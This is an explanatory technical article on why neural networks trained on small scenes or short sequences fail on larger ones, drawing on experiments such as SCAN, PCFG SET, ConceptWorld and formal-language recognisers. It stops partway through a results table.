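# Why neural networks fail to extrapolate from short to long compositional inputs

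## What does it mean to train on short inputs and test on long ones?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers now are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network on examples with known labels, changing the weights a little at a time until its answers match the labels. They then test it on inputs it wasn't trained on. In these tests, a network can be nearly perfect on small inputs and fail on larger ones, even though the same rule determines the correct answer for both.

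A compositional input consists of reusable parts, such as the objects in a scene or the words in a sentence, and the correct answer follows from the parts and their arrangement. The input's size is the number of parts. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for a network's ability to answer correctly on inputs larger than any it was trained on. The term comes from work on strings of symbols, but it applies equally to scenes and graphs.

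For example, a network might receive pictures of coloured shapes in a row. There are five shapes and two colours, which makes ten kinds of object. The network must output "yes" if at least two objects in the picture are of the same kind, and "no" otherwise. It trains on pictures of one, two or three objects and learns to classify new pictures of that size almost without error, but it is then tested on pictures of seven objects.

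The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs and labels occur in the training data. In this example it gives seven-object scenes a probability of zero. That makes them out-of-distribution, meaning inputs of a kind that the training distribution never or almost never produces. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers test language systems, splits such a distribution into two factors:

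p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor is the probability of the input x. The second is the probability of the label y given that input, which amounts to the rule. Going from three objects to seven changes p(x) but not p(y | x), which is called covariate shift. The survey rates it the easiest kind of shift to handle without further training. Length is an awkward case, though, because a seven-object scene could not have appeared in training. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) points out that much of the theory of distribution shift assumes every test input could have appeared there, perhaps more rarely.

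### From three objects to seven

The direct way to apply the rule is to compare every object with every other. A row of n objects contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons grows from 3 for three objects to 21 for seven. The number of possible rows grows much faster, by a factor of ten with each added object.

| Objects | Pairs | Possible rows | Rows with a matching pair |
|---|---|---|---|
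| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 28% |
| 7 | 21 | 10,000,000 | 94% |

The last column shows why testing on random rows can mislead. On random seven-object rows, a network that always answers "yes" scores 94%. A network that leans towards "no", which is right for 72% of three-object rows, scores very badly on them. Neither score depends much on whether the network learned the rule, so the tester has to pick equal numbers of "yes" and "no" scenes at three objects and at seven.

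A network could store all 1,110 rows of up to three objects as a list. Even ten million rows would fit into a large training set, but ten kinds of object is very few. In *Learning and generalization of compositional descriptions of visual scenes*, Frady, Kent and colleagues (2023) used a richer set of objects. They trained a network to describe images of one to three handwritten digits, where each digit could have any of 7 colours and 9 locations. That gives 630 possible objects, 396,900 scenes with two of them and over 250 million with three. A third of their 550,000 training images had three digits, so the training set covered less than a thousandth of the three-digit scenes. With seven digits, there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ scenes. No training set can include them all, so the network has to describe nearly all of them correctly without having been trained on them.

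### Larger inputs and new combinations

An input can be new because it has more parts than the training inputs, or because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Researchers call success on larger inputs productivity and success on new combinations systematicity. A network can have one without the other. Frady and colleagues trained a network on scenes of at most three digits, and it could identify all the digits in scenes of four. They then removed every image with a 7 in the bottom-right corner from the training data. The remaining images still included 7s elsewhere and other digits in that corner, but the network never reported a 7 there at test time.

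Ahuja and Mansouri formally separate the two ideas, using multiplication as an example. Suppose a network learns to multiply two numbers between 0 and 1, but its training pairs all come from a diamond in the middle of the square of possible pairs. The training data can include 0.9 × 0.5 but not 0.9 × 0.9. The network shows what they call compositional generalisation, which corresponds to systematicity, if it also answers correctly in the missing corners of the square. It shows length generalisation if it correctly multiplies three or more numbers. Both definitions require zero error, and length generalisation requires it at every length, which is a far stricter standard than any experiment can check.

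Both terms became prominent through an argument about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units, the ancestor of today's neural networks. They argued that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences with finite means, so the mind must build its representations out of parts. A computer can handle more sentences by adding memory without changing its program, whereas adding memory to a network means rewiring it. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had already denied that unlimited capacity was essential to human thought, and pointed to how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn found this reply weak, but they set productivity aside and rested their case on systematicity, which doesn't depend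 on unlimited capacity. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had only memorised a phrase book might well understand just one of them.

They concluded that the mind, at the level of thought, is not such a network. Whether a trained network can nonetheless handle larger inputs or new combinations has to be tested by experiment, using cases beyond the familiar ones. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows why. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to combine them, while another has memorized each sentence separately. Both behave identically on those hundred sentences. An experimenter can tell them apart by introducing a new name in a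 single sentence and checking whether each speaker can use it with the other nine predicates.

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, turned this tradition into five tests for networks that process sequences. Their systematicity test pairs words that never occurred together in training. Their productivity test trains on shorter sequences and tests on longer ones. The other three check whether a network treats synonyms alike (substitutivity), works out smaller phrases before the larger ones that contain them (localism), and applies a rule even to exceptions (overgeneralisation). As they note, productivity also requires recombining known parts, so a seven-object scene is usually new in both its length and its combinations. To find out which of the two caused an error, a tester also needs three-object scenes with combinations that the training data left out.

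The definitions are less settled for images. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey, argues that nobody has clearly defined productivity or systematicity for visual perception, because images lack an agreed syntax. Benchmark builders choose their own unit of length. *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (2020) tests productivity by going from sequences of two squares to sequences of three. *CREPE* (2022) uses captions for photographs and increases the described part of the scene from four elements to twelve. When an image shows separate shapes on a plain background, the obvious unit is the object.

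### Errors that add up

Suppose the network has learned the rule but misreads 2% of the objects, at random and independently. It then reads every object correctly in a three-object scene with probability 0.98³, or 94%, and in a seven-object scene with probability 0.98⁷, or 87%. The score drops even though the network has learned the right rule. If the 2% error rate applies to each comparison of two objects instead, the figures are 94% for the three pairs in the smaller scene and 65% for the twenty-one pairs in the larger one. A tester therefore has to consider where the errors arise before deciding how large a drop is suspicious. These figures are somewhat pessimistic for yes-or-no questions, because a single misreading often leaves the answer unchanged.

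Measured accuracy tends to fall faster than this. In the digit experiment, accuracy on whole scenes was above 90% for one object, nearly 80% for two and about 50% for three. Independent errors at a rate of 10% per object would give 81% for two, close to the result, but 73% for three. All of these sizes occurred in training, so accuracy can fall steeply even within the training distribution.

Large language models show the same pattern on long outputs. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and other leading models of that year, without tools, on tasks that repeat one operation N times. In the simplest task, the model replaces each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, so no position depends on any other. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate β, the share of fully correct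 answers would fall as e^(−βN). The data ruled out this curve for all 19 model-task combinations. Accuracy stayed near perfect for short strings and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344. Several steeper curves fitted about equally well, and the cause is still unknown. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long written procedures, also found more errors at greater lengths than a constant rate predicts for most models and tasks, though Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the constant-rate curve on two tasks.

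The calculation is still worth doing every time, because it shows how much of the drop in accuracy needs further explanation. If a network reads single objects with 98% accuracy, reading errors alone could lower its accuracy on seven objects to about 87% (0.98⁷), so a score of 87% is no reason to doubt that it learned the rule. A score of 55% on a balanced yes-or-no test is a reason for doubt, since guessing would score 50%.

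### Crowded scenes and missing labels

The product 0.98⁷ assumes that each object is as easy to read among six others as among two. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained networks to recognise single digits and then placed other characters next to them, without any overlap. The correct label depended only on the target digit, but accuracy fell with more neighbours and with closer ones. Training with neighbours helped only partly. Networks trained with neighbours always 120 pixels away did well at that distance, but at 240 pixels they did worse than on isolated digits, so unfamiliar spacing reduced accuracy even when it left more room.

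A scene with more objects also tends to contain more coloured pixels. *Understanding the Ability of Deep Neural Networks to Count Connected Components* (2021) points out that a network can estimate the number of objects from the total number of coloured pixels if the average object size stays the same. The pixel total is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the rule. One of the paper's counting networks predicted well on only one test set, whose objects had nearly the same average size as those in training.

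Counting adds a further difficulty, because when the question changes from "do two objects match?" to "how many objects are there?", the correct label for the test scenes, "seven", has never occurred in training. *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls such an input an open-set example. A classifier with outputs for only "one", "two" and "three" cannot answer "seven", whatever it has learned. Adding an output for "seven" hardly helps, because "seven" was wrong for every training picture, so training pushed its score down each time. According to *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024), ordinary classifiers confidently assign inputs from unknown classes to known ones. If a network answers "three" for a picture of seven objects, that is therefore little evidence about whether it could have counted them.

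Networks that generate sequences face another form of this problem because they must also produce a marker that ends the output. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained to predict this marker with networks trained without it, and made both continue to the correct length. On a task of closing brackets, the networks trained without the marker extrapolated well to ten times the training length. Learning when to stop had made the other networks' internal states depend on positions in short sequences.

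### What a fair test holds fixed

The yes-or-no rule about matching objects avoids the problem of the missing label, and using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" scenes removes the advantage of guessing the more common answer. If the training objects always fill the first three places of the row, the last four places are empty in every training picture, and testing on seven objects repeats the experiment with the missing corner. Scattering one to three objects over all seven places prevents this, provided every kind of object appears in every place.

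Size and spacing are harder to control, because object size, total area and density cannot all stay constant as the number of objects grows. Seven objects cover 7/3 the area of three objects of the same size. To keep the total area constant, each object must shrink to 3/7 of its former area, and to keep the density constant, the picture must grow. Researchers usually change one factor at a time. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on counting, using one set of images with constant object size, another with constant total area, and a third that packs the objects into an outline of roughly constant length. Holding total area constant raised the accuracy of the three weakest models from 20% to 32%. Tighter packing made almost no difference to any group, so the effect of crowding needs to be measured in each case.

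*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to training and test sets. One split trains on one or two objects and tests on three or four, on grids of the same size. Another enlarges only the grid, and a third enlarges only the objects. The objects never touch or overlap. For the row of coloured shapes, a tester can also space the objects in some of the three-object training groups as closely as the seven in the test row. An object in the middle of the test row will still have more neighbours than any object in training.

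## How well do networks trained on small scenes handle larger ones?

Few published experiments meet all of these conditions. The closest to the row of coloured shapes is in *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models*, which uses ConceptWorld, a program that draws simple pictures from logical definitions. The images were 32 by 32 pixels and showed rows of touching squares, each red or blue. The networks had to classify each row as all red, all blue or mixed. They trained on rows of one and two squares and were tested on rows of three, five and seven.

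A row is mixed if it contains at least one red square and at least one blue square. This is easier to detect than a matching pair because the network only has to detect each colour, without comparing two squares.

The study compared networks of similar size, with 400,000 to 600,000 weights each. The simplest is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the image. ResNet is a deeper convolutional network, and one version had already been trained on photographs. WReN and PrediNet have extra components for detecting relations between parts of an image. The table gives each network's F1 score for mixed rows, averaged over ten training runs. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of mixed rows the network finds with the share of its "mixed" answers that are right.

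| Network | 3 squares | 5 squares | 7 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pretrained on photographs | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| ResNet | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| CNN | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| WReN | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| PrediNet | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| MLP | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for single-colour rows are much higher, and at seven squares the CNN still had about 0.8 for both red and blue. But a network that never answers "mixed" and divides the mixed rows evenly between red and blue also scores exactly 0.8 on each. The MLP did this at five and seven squares, apparently because it had learned to average the colour of the pixels.

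Accumulated reading errors can't explain this. If a network sometimes misread a square, it would mistake red rows for mixed ones more often as the rows got longer, because a single misread square makes a red row look mixed. Instead, the networks mistook mixed rows for single-colour ones. At seven squares, the pretrained ResNet's three scores almost exactly match those of a network that gets every single-colour row right but mistakes just over half of the mixed rows for single-colour ones. One possible reason is that every mixed row in training was half red and half blue, whereas a row of seven can have six red squares and one blue.

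### Chains and nested questions

A second ConceptWorld test used chains of keys and locks. A key opens the lock of the same colour, which has another key or a gem behind it. The network had to distinguish chains that lead to the gem from broken chains. It trained on chains with one or two locks and was tested on chains with three and five.

No network did much better than guessing, even on chains of length three. WReN had the best score for complete chains, but only because it labeled nearly every chain complete. At length five, it labeled 451 of 499 complete chains and 450 of 499 broken chains as complete. The published scores start at length three, so we can't tell from them whether the networks failed to extend the rule or had never learned it for one and two locks.

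Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, gave each network a ten-by-ten grid of coloured letters and a question about it. The simplest questions, such as whether an orange "t" exists, have depth 1. A question of depth 3 contains a condition: if a pink "t" exists, give the location of the blue "z", otherwise give the shape of the green object. Each further condition along a branch adds two levels. The researchers trained the networks on questions of depths 1 and 3 and tested them on depths 5 and 7.

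Two of the six designs were recurrent networks, which read the question piece by piece. Three were transformers, which process all the pieces together and use attention, a weighted average, to pass information between them. The sixth was a Perceiver, a transformer that collects information from the question and the grid in a separate set of internal vectors. All six learned their training set of about 60 million examples but scored at or below chance on both greater depths. When the training questions had only depth 1, the networks already did badly at depth 3. Neither more layers nor a different way of encoding positions helped.

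This collapse is also too steep for accumulated error to explain. A depth-3 question takes two operations, checking the condition and answering the branch it selects. Depth 5 takes at most three and depth 7 at most four. In a companion experiment, the Perceiver correctly answered 75% of new depth-3 questions from the training distribution. If the error rate per operation stayed constant, accuracy would be about 65% at depth 5 and 57% at depth 7. Chance accuracy is far lower, about a third for questions with one operation.

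Ito and colleagues suggest that a new combination of words still fits a form of question seen in training, whereas a deeper question has a form the networks never saw. They lengthened the question without enlarging the scene, so their results are as much evidence about long sequences as about large scenes. The networks were also small and trained from scratch.

### More objects, same rule

The same researchers ran another test that did add objects. They trained networks on depth-1 questions about grids with one to five distractors (objects the question doesn't ask about) and tested them with 10, 20, 30 and 40. The Perceiver and a transformer with cross-attention, where the question determines how much weight each part of the grid gets, remained highly accurate. One of the recurrent networks and the two plainer transformers did fairly well with 10 distractors but much worse with 20. Adding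 layers to a plain transformer improved its results.

Each of these questions depends on only one object, which it names. The test is also easier than it looks. The transformers and the Perceiver always receive the grid as 100 tokens, one per cell, whether or not the cell is empty, so the input is the same length for forty objects as for two.

In the Game of Hidden Rules, the network's input does grow with the number of objects. The game has a board of six by six squares with a bucket at each corner, and nine pieces, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. On every move, the player picks a piece and a bucket. If the move fits a rule that the player is never told, the game removes the piece; otherwise, it rejects the move. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the game. The agents lose a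 point for each rejected move and learn by trial and error to avoid rejections. Each move is close to a classification task, though not strictly one, because the agent has to decide which pairs of piece and bucket the rule allows.

They trained a separate agent for each rule on boards of nine pieces and then tested it on boards of sixteen. The agent was a transformer. It received every piece as its own list of numbers for colour, shape and position, along with the six most recent boards on which it had made an accepted move. The error rate rose for most rules. Mathew and colleagues plot it rule by rule and describe the differences in words:

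| Kind of rule | Rise in error from 9 to 16 pieces |
|---|---|
| Each colour, or each shape, goes to its own bucket | Comparatively modest |
| Pieces must go in a set order | Often substantially larger |
| The rule involves many pieces at once | Often substantially larger |

The difference makes sense because some rules depend on more of the board than others. If red pieces go to the first bucket, a red piece belongs there whatever else is on the board, so the seven extra pieces are irrelevant. Another rule requires the agent to clear the board in reading order, from left to right and top to bottom. The agent must then check that no remaining piece comes before the chosen one, which means checking eight other pieces on a full board of nine and fifteen on a full board of sixteen. Mathew and colleagues similarly attribute the difference to ordering rules needing longer sequences of objects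 and more complex relations than training contained.

Under an ordering rule, random guessing also succeeds less often on larger boards. A randomly chosen bucket is right one time in four under a colour rule, whatever the board size. The reading-order rule allows only one piece to go at a time, so a randomly chosen piece is right one time in nine at the start of a nine-piece game and one time in sixteen at the start of a sixteen-piece game. Some of the extra error on the larger board would therefore appear even if an agent guessed equally often on both.

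Each move is judged separately, so errors don't accumulate as they do when a whole scene has to be right. If anything, the test is lenient, because an error rate averaged over whole games includes boards of familiar sizes. Each accepted move removes a piece, so a sixteen-piece game is down to nine pieces after seven accepted moves, and the agent has practiced with every number of pieces from nine down to one.

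The agent's design has nine slots for pieces and 36 outputs, one for each pairing of a slot with a bucket. The larger boards, with sixteen pieces, need sixteen slots and 64 outputs, and it is unclear from the account of the test where the extra ones came from. If they existed but stayed empty during training, the agent had no chance to learn to use them, the same problem as with the empty places in the row of shapes. That probably isn't the main cause, since unusable slots would have hurt performance on the colour rules as well.

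The researchers call all this work exploratory. They usually trained five agents per rule and made hundreds of comparisons, so they don't assign a confidence level to any single result.

A separate test kept the number of pieces the same and changed their positions. Agents that received the board as a grid were trained with pieces only on alternate squares, like the white squares of a chessboard. Their error rates were typically 25–35% when all the pieces stood on those squares, and commonly 55–75% when at least one piece stood on an unfamiliar square. Scattering the training objects over every position, as in the row of shapes, avoids this problem.

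### Counting

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, examined whether a CNN can acquire a sense of number. Earlier researchers had reported that 9.6% of the units in one layer of an object-recognition network responded selectively to particular numbers. Zhang and Wu found that these units disappeared when the test included more images, and that an untrained network had an even higher share of them, 12.8%, on the original small test.

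They then trained a CNN to count, using 9,600 pictures of dots and other shapes. It had sixteen possible answers: 1, 2 and the even numbers from 4 to 30. It was right 95.6% of the time on new pictures of the same sort, but accuracy fell to 64.2% when they widened the range of object sizes by 50%. Accuracy stayed highest for small groups, at 95% for one object and 88% for four, compared with 76% for six and 36% for thirty. The researchers relate this to subitizing, the human ability to recognize the number of things in a small group at a glance.

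Only the sizes of the objects were new in this test. All sixteen numbers had occurred in training, so the result doesn't show a failure on larger scenes. The good scores up to four don't need a special explanation. If the new sizes made the network go wrong on each object with a probability of 4.7%, as the score for one object implies, independent errors would give scores of 82% for four objects, 75% for six and 24% for thirty. The real scores were slightly better at six and clearly better at four and thirty.

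More recently, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity*, trained EfficientNet-B0, a standard image network, on photographs with one to nine faces and tested it on photographs with up to eighteen. The network outputs a number rather than choosing a label from a list, so it could in principle answer "eighteen". They repeated the experiment on two collections of photographs, each with the same number of pictures for every count.

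| Collection | Average error, 1–9 faces | Average error, 10–18 faces | Average undercount at 18 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIDER FACE | 1.66 | 7.73 | 11.68 |
| Open Images | 1.62 | 7.49 | 11.25 |

The network output six or seven on average for scenes with eighteen people. Its output hardly rose as the number of people increased from ten to eighteen.

The network had barely learned to count in the first place, so this is a less dramatic failure to extend a rule than it sounds. A program that always answers "five" has an average error of 2.2 on one to nine faces, only about half a face worse than the trained network.

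Crowding also contributes, since the same network still undercounted photographs with more faces after training on all eighteen counts. CSRNet, a network designed for counting crowds, was also trained on every count, and its average error was 3.1 to 3.7 for photographs with 13–18 faces, compared with 1.7 to 2.4 for those with 1–6. If the two networks are roughly comparable, crowding accounts for less than half of the error on the larger groups, and the missing training examples account for most of the rest.

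Large vision-language models show the same drop in accuracy. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model counted Go stones perfectly up to 49, the most in any training picture, but almost never counted larger numbers correctly. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that a model given extra training on counts of one to ten was 48% accurate on 11–20 dots and 18% accurate on 21–30.

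### From three digits to four

The digit network of Frady and colleagues handled scenes with four digits after training on scenes with at most three. One extra object is the smallest possible increase, and they show the result in a figure without stating an accuracy.

Its design also did much of the work. Every colour, digit, row and column has a fixed code, a random list of 1,000 numbers that are each +1 or −1. Multiplying the four codes of an object entry by entry gives a code for the object, and adding up the objects gives a code s for the scene:

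s = Σᵢ colourᵢ ⊙ digitᵢ ⊙ rowᵢ ⊙ columnᵢ

The network, an MLP, learns to produce s from the picture. A separate decoder then searches s for one object, subtracts that object's code and starts again on the remainder. The decoder uses the fixed codes, so it doesn't have to learn anything about scenes.

A fourth digit then adds one more term to the sum and one more round of decoding. The designers built in the fact that a scene is the sum of its objects, so the network did not have to learn it from the training data. The network itself only has to produce somewhat larger numbers than before. The codes of different objects are nearly unrelated, so the length of the vector s grows roughly with the square root of the number of objects. It increases by about 15% from three digits to four but would increase by 53% from three to seven, so success with four digits is weak evidence of success with seven.

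The new combinations in a four-digit scene probably reduce the network's performance only slightly. With two digits, about a third of the test combinations had occurred in training, and the network did practically as well on the new ones. The task also never requires the network to determine how one digit relates to another.

Other designs have handled more than one extra object. Of two image generators trained on scenes of up to three objects, one generated scenes of up to seven, while the other could not go beyond three. Slot models and neurosymbolic models build even more of the scene's structure into the network.

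### Which tasks degrade slowly and which collapse

The number of objects the rule relates predicts these results better than the number of objects in the scene. When the answer depends on only one object, as in sending a red piece to its bucket or finding a named letter among forty distractors, performance declines slowly, or hardly at all, as scenes grow. It gets much worse when the rule puts the pieces in order. On nested questions, where each step depends on the one before, performance falls to chance as soon as the nesting is deeper than in training.

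The mixed rows of squares don't quite fit this. Their rule needs only two detections, yet the CNN fell to 0.05 at seven squares while the pretrained ResNet kept 0.65, so architecture and pretraining matter too.

Visual crowding can't explain the results on nested questions or hidden rules, because those networks received each object as clean numbers rather than pixels. It could affect the results on rows, where a middle square touches a neighbour on both sides, which never happened in training. But a row of three already has such a square, and both ResNets scored at least 0.98 there. Immediate neighbours therefore don't explain the drop in scores from three squares to seven, although each square's wider surroundings keep changing as the row grows.

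The nested questions and the mixed rows provide the strongest evidence of failure, followed by the ordering rules, where the direction of the effect is clear but its size is not. The evidence from counting is weaker, because the number-sense result is consistent with accumulated error and involved no new numbers, and the face-counting network had hardly learned to count. None of these experiments varies only the number of objects in a picture while requiring a network to compare separate objects, as the matching rule does.

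## How well do networks trained on short sequences handle longer ones?

Size is easier to control in strings of symbols than in pictures, because adding symbols doesn't crowd or shrink the ones already there. Testers can also generate as many strings of each length as they need. The best-known test of this kind uses SCAN, a small artificial language of commands.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN for networks that turn one sequence into another. The network receives a command in simplified English and must output the matching actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct output is:

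LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" puts two left turns before the action. "Around left" puts one left turn before the action and does the pair four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them. The language has 13 words and 20,910 commands, none longer than nine words.

In the length split, Lake and Baroni trained networks on all 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. For example, the test command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs 25 actions, 16 for the part before "and" and 9 for the part after it.

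They tested 180 recurrent network designs. The best overall was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory cell. When it trained on a random 80% of all commands, it got 99.7% of the rest right. Nearly a fifth of those test commands need 24 or more actions, so long outputs aren't hard in themselves. On the length split, the same design scored 13.8%, and the best score of any design was 20.8%.

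The LSTM's few successes were almost all on the shortest test outputs, with a sharp drop between 25 and 26 actions. All were on commands of eight or nine words, the same length as every training command that produced 20 or more actions. The network failed on commands like "jump around left thrice", which has only four words but needs 24 actions.

The test commands require longer outputs than the training commands, but the commands themselves run up to nine words in both sets. SCAN is therefore a less direct test for classifiers, which always output a single label.

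### The missing phrase

Most test commands in the length split also contain new combinations of words, in addition to requiring longer outputs. Newman and colleagues point out that about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase like "walk around left thrice". That phrase needs 24 actions by itself, so it never occurs in training, although "walk around left twice" does.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) tested new combinations separately from length. It used the same LSTM design and removed phrases from the training data without limiting output length.

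| Phrases missing from training | Accuracy on commands that contain them |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" only | 98.4% |
| "opposite right" after any of four verbs | 47.6% |
| "right" directly after any of four verbs | 23.5% |
| "around right" after any of four verbs | 2.5% |

The network failed on most commands like "run right", even though that command needs only two actions and the training data included "run left" and "run around right". A missing combination can therefore cause a failure as severe as the one on the length split. The network did much better when the training data included the same phrase with another verb. Examples of "look around right" were enough for almost perfect accuracy on "jump around right".

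In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) generated over a hundred variants of SCAN. Accuracy rose with the number of different constructions in the training data, both on new structures and on familiar words in new positions. They conclude that earlier failures on new structures came mainly from training sets with too few kinds of structure, not from a weakness of the transformer itself.

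Researchers disagree about whether SCAN's length split is a fair test. Lake and Baroni call it fair for any system that translates the commands correctly, since someone who knows "walk around", "jump" and "and" can immediately combine them. On a stricter view, a test is fair only if the training data include every operation with every kind of phrase it can apply to. The length split would fail this standard because "thrice" never follows "walk around left" in training. Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict.

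Newman and colleagues also raised the training limit from 22 to 26 actions, which added some short commands with the missing phrase to the training set. An LSTM's score on the remaining, longer commands rose from 16% to 61%, but a transformer's stayed at 0%, so the missing phrase isn't the only obstacle.

### Longer chains of operations

In PCFG SET, the artificial task that Hupkes and colleagues used for their five tests, the input itself can grow without limit. Each input lists operations and the letters to apply them to. For example, "append swap F G H , repeat I J" has three operations. Swap exchanges the first and last letters of F G H, repeat doubles I J, and append joins the results into H G F I J I J.

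In the productivity test, networks trained on inputs with at most eight operations and were tested on inputs with 9 to 35. The test inputs averaged 11.5 operations, so most were only slightly over the training limit. The table compares scores on this test with scores on an ordinary test, where training and test inputs have the same mix of lengths. It also gives the score to expect if each operation had the same independent risk of error in both tests.

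| Network | Ordinary test | Expected on longer inputs | Actual score on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 79% | 59% | 30% |
| Convolutional | 85% | 69% | 31% |
| Transformer | 92% | 83% | 50% |

The expected scores are only a rough guide, because a constant error rate doesn't describe the networks well even in the ordinary test. All three were close to perfect on short inputs in that test and made most of their errors on long ones.

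Hupkes and colleagues therefore made a closer comparison, with networks whose training included some long inputs. The transformer did worse without those examples at every number of operations. The recurrent and convolutional networks did about as badly with or without them, which suggests that long chains are hard for these networks even when training includes some.

New combinations of operations also matter. When the training data kept the usual mix of lengths but left out four pairs of neighbouring operations, the transformer scored 72% on inputs containing those pairs, and the other two networks scored 53% and 56%.

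### Accepting and rejecting strings

SCAN and PCFG SET require the network to write a sequence. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2025) tested classification instead. A formal language is a set of strings, usually defined by a rule, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. A recogniser reads a string and either accepts it as a member of the language or rejects it.

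After the last symbol, the network has a vector hₙ that depends on the whole string. A final layer turns it into a probability of acceptance:

p(accept) = σ(w · hₙ + b)

Training determines the weights w and b along with the rest of the network. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the network accepts the string if that value is at least ½.

Many earlier experiments trained networks to predict the next symbol, or the set of symbols that could come next, which gives the network feedback at every position. With brackets, the list of allowed next symbols shows which bracket is still open. A recogniser gets only one yes-or-no label for the whole string, so it has to learn the intermediate steps without that feedback. It also needs examples of strings that break the rule. Butoi and colleagues made half of these at random and the other half by changing valid strings,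 usually in only a few places.

The researchers used 18 languages. They trained each network on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 500. The table shows results for nine of the languages. The number before each slash is the average accuracy of ten networks developed only with strings of up to 40 symbols. The number after it is the best accuracy among 40 networks for which the researchers also used strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop training and which version to keep.

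| Which strings belong to the language | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last symbols are the same | 99% / 100% | 60% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| First symbol is 1 | 98% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 94% / 100% |
| More 1s than 0s | 97% / 100% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 100% |
| 01 repeated any number of times | 72% / 86% | 97% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Odd number of 1s | 56% / 60% | 71% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
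| Correct arithmetic with remainders after division by 5 | 69% / 88% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| Balanced brackets, at most three deep | 70% / 82% | 95% / 100% | 91% / 98% |
| A string, a marker and the same string again | 63% / 86% | 76% / 95% | 69% / 95% |
| A string followed by its mirror image | 58% / 63% | 72% / 81% | 76% / 88% |

The best transformers recognised only the first three languages at greater lengths, and the score for "more 1s than 0s" was perfect only after rounding. The best LSTMs recognised these three and also repeated 01, odd numbers of 1s and arithmetic with remainders. The simple recurrent network recognised all of these except "more 1s than 0s", and also recognised the brackets. No network was perfect on any of the nine languages left out of the table.

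The middling scores are less impressive than they look, because a network can score about 75% on the language of repeated 01s by accepting every valid string and rejecting every random one, even if it wrongly accepts all the slightly altered strings. The transformer's errors on this language and on the brackets were concentrated on strings one or two changes away from a valid one.

The low scores are also hard to interpret because only about 8% of the test strings have 40 symbols or fewer. A network that is perfect up to 40 symbols and guesses on longer strings would score 54%. The transformer's 56% on odd numbers of 1s is close to this, but that score could also come from a network that had barely learned the rule on short strings.

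A recurrent network can be capable of representing a rule and still fail to learn it from short strings. The simple recurrent network averaged 60% accuracy at checking whether the first and last symbols match, although its best run was perfect. Which rules transfer to longer inputs also depends on the architecture. Transformers, for example, tend to do badly when changing one symbol often changes the answer, as it always does when the task is to decide whether a count is odd or even.

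Results from networks that output sequences don't necessarily carry over to classifiers. An earlier study had networks output strings for similar tasks. Its transformers did poorly at matching first and last symbols, while its recurrent networks did very well. The classifiers' average results were the reverse. Accuracy in the earlier study also often fell sharply with length, whereas the classifiers' average loss, the quantity that training minimises, usually stayed stable.

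### Learning when to stop

Training a network to output an end marker can make it much worse at handling longer sequences, as Newman and colleagues found in an experiment with brackets. They trained LSTMs on sequences of about 200 brackets and tested them on sequences of about 2,000, with nesting up to six deep in both. They counted how often a network put more than 80% of the probability it gave to closing brackets on the correct one. Networks trained with the end marker did so 68% of the time, compared with 98% for networks trained without it.

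They repeated the comparison on SCAN's length split. In two of the three tests below, they again made the networks continue to the correct length.

| Training and test | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
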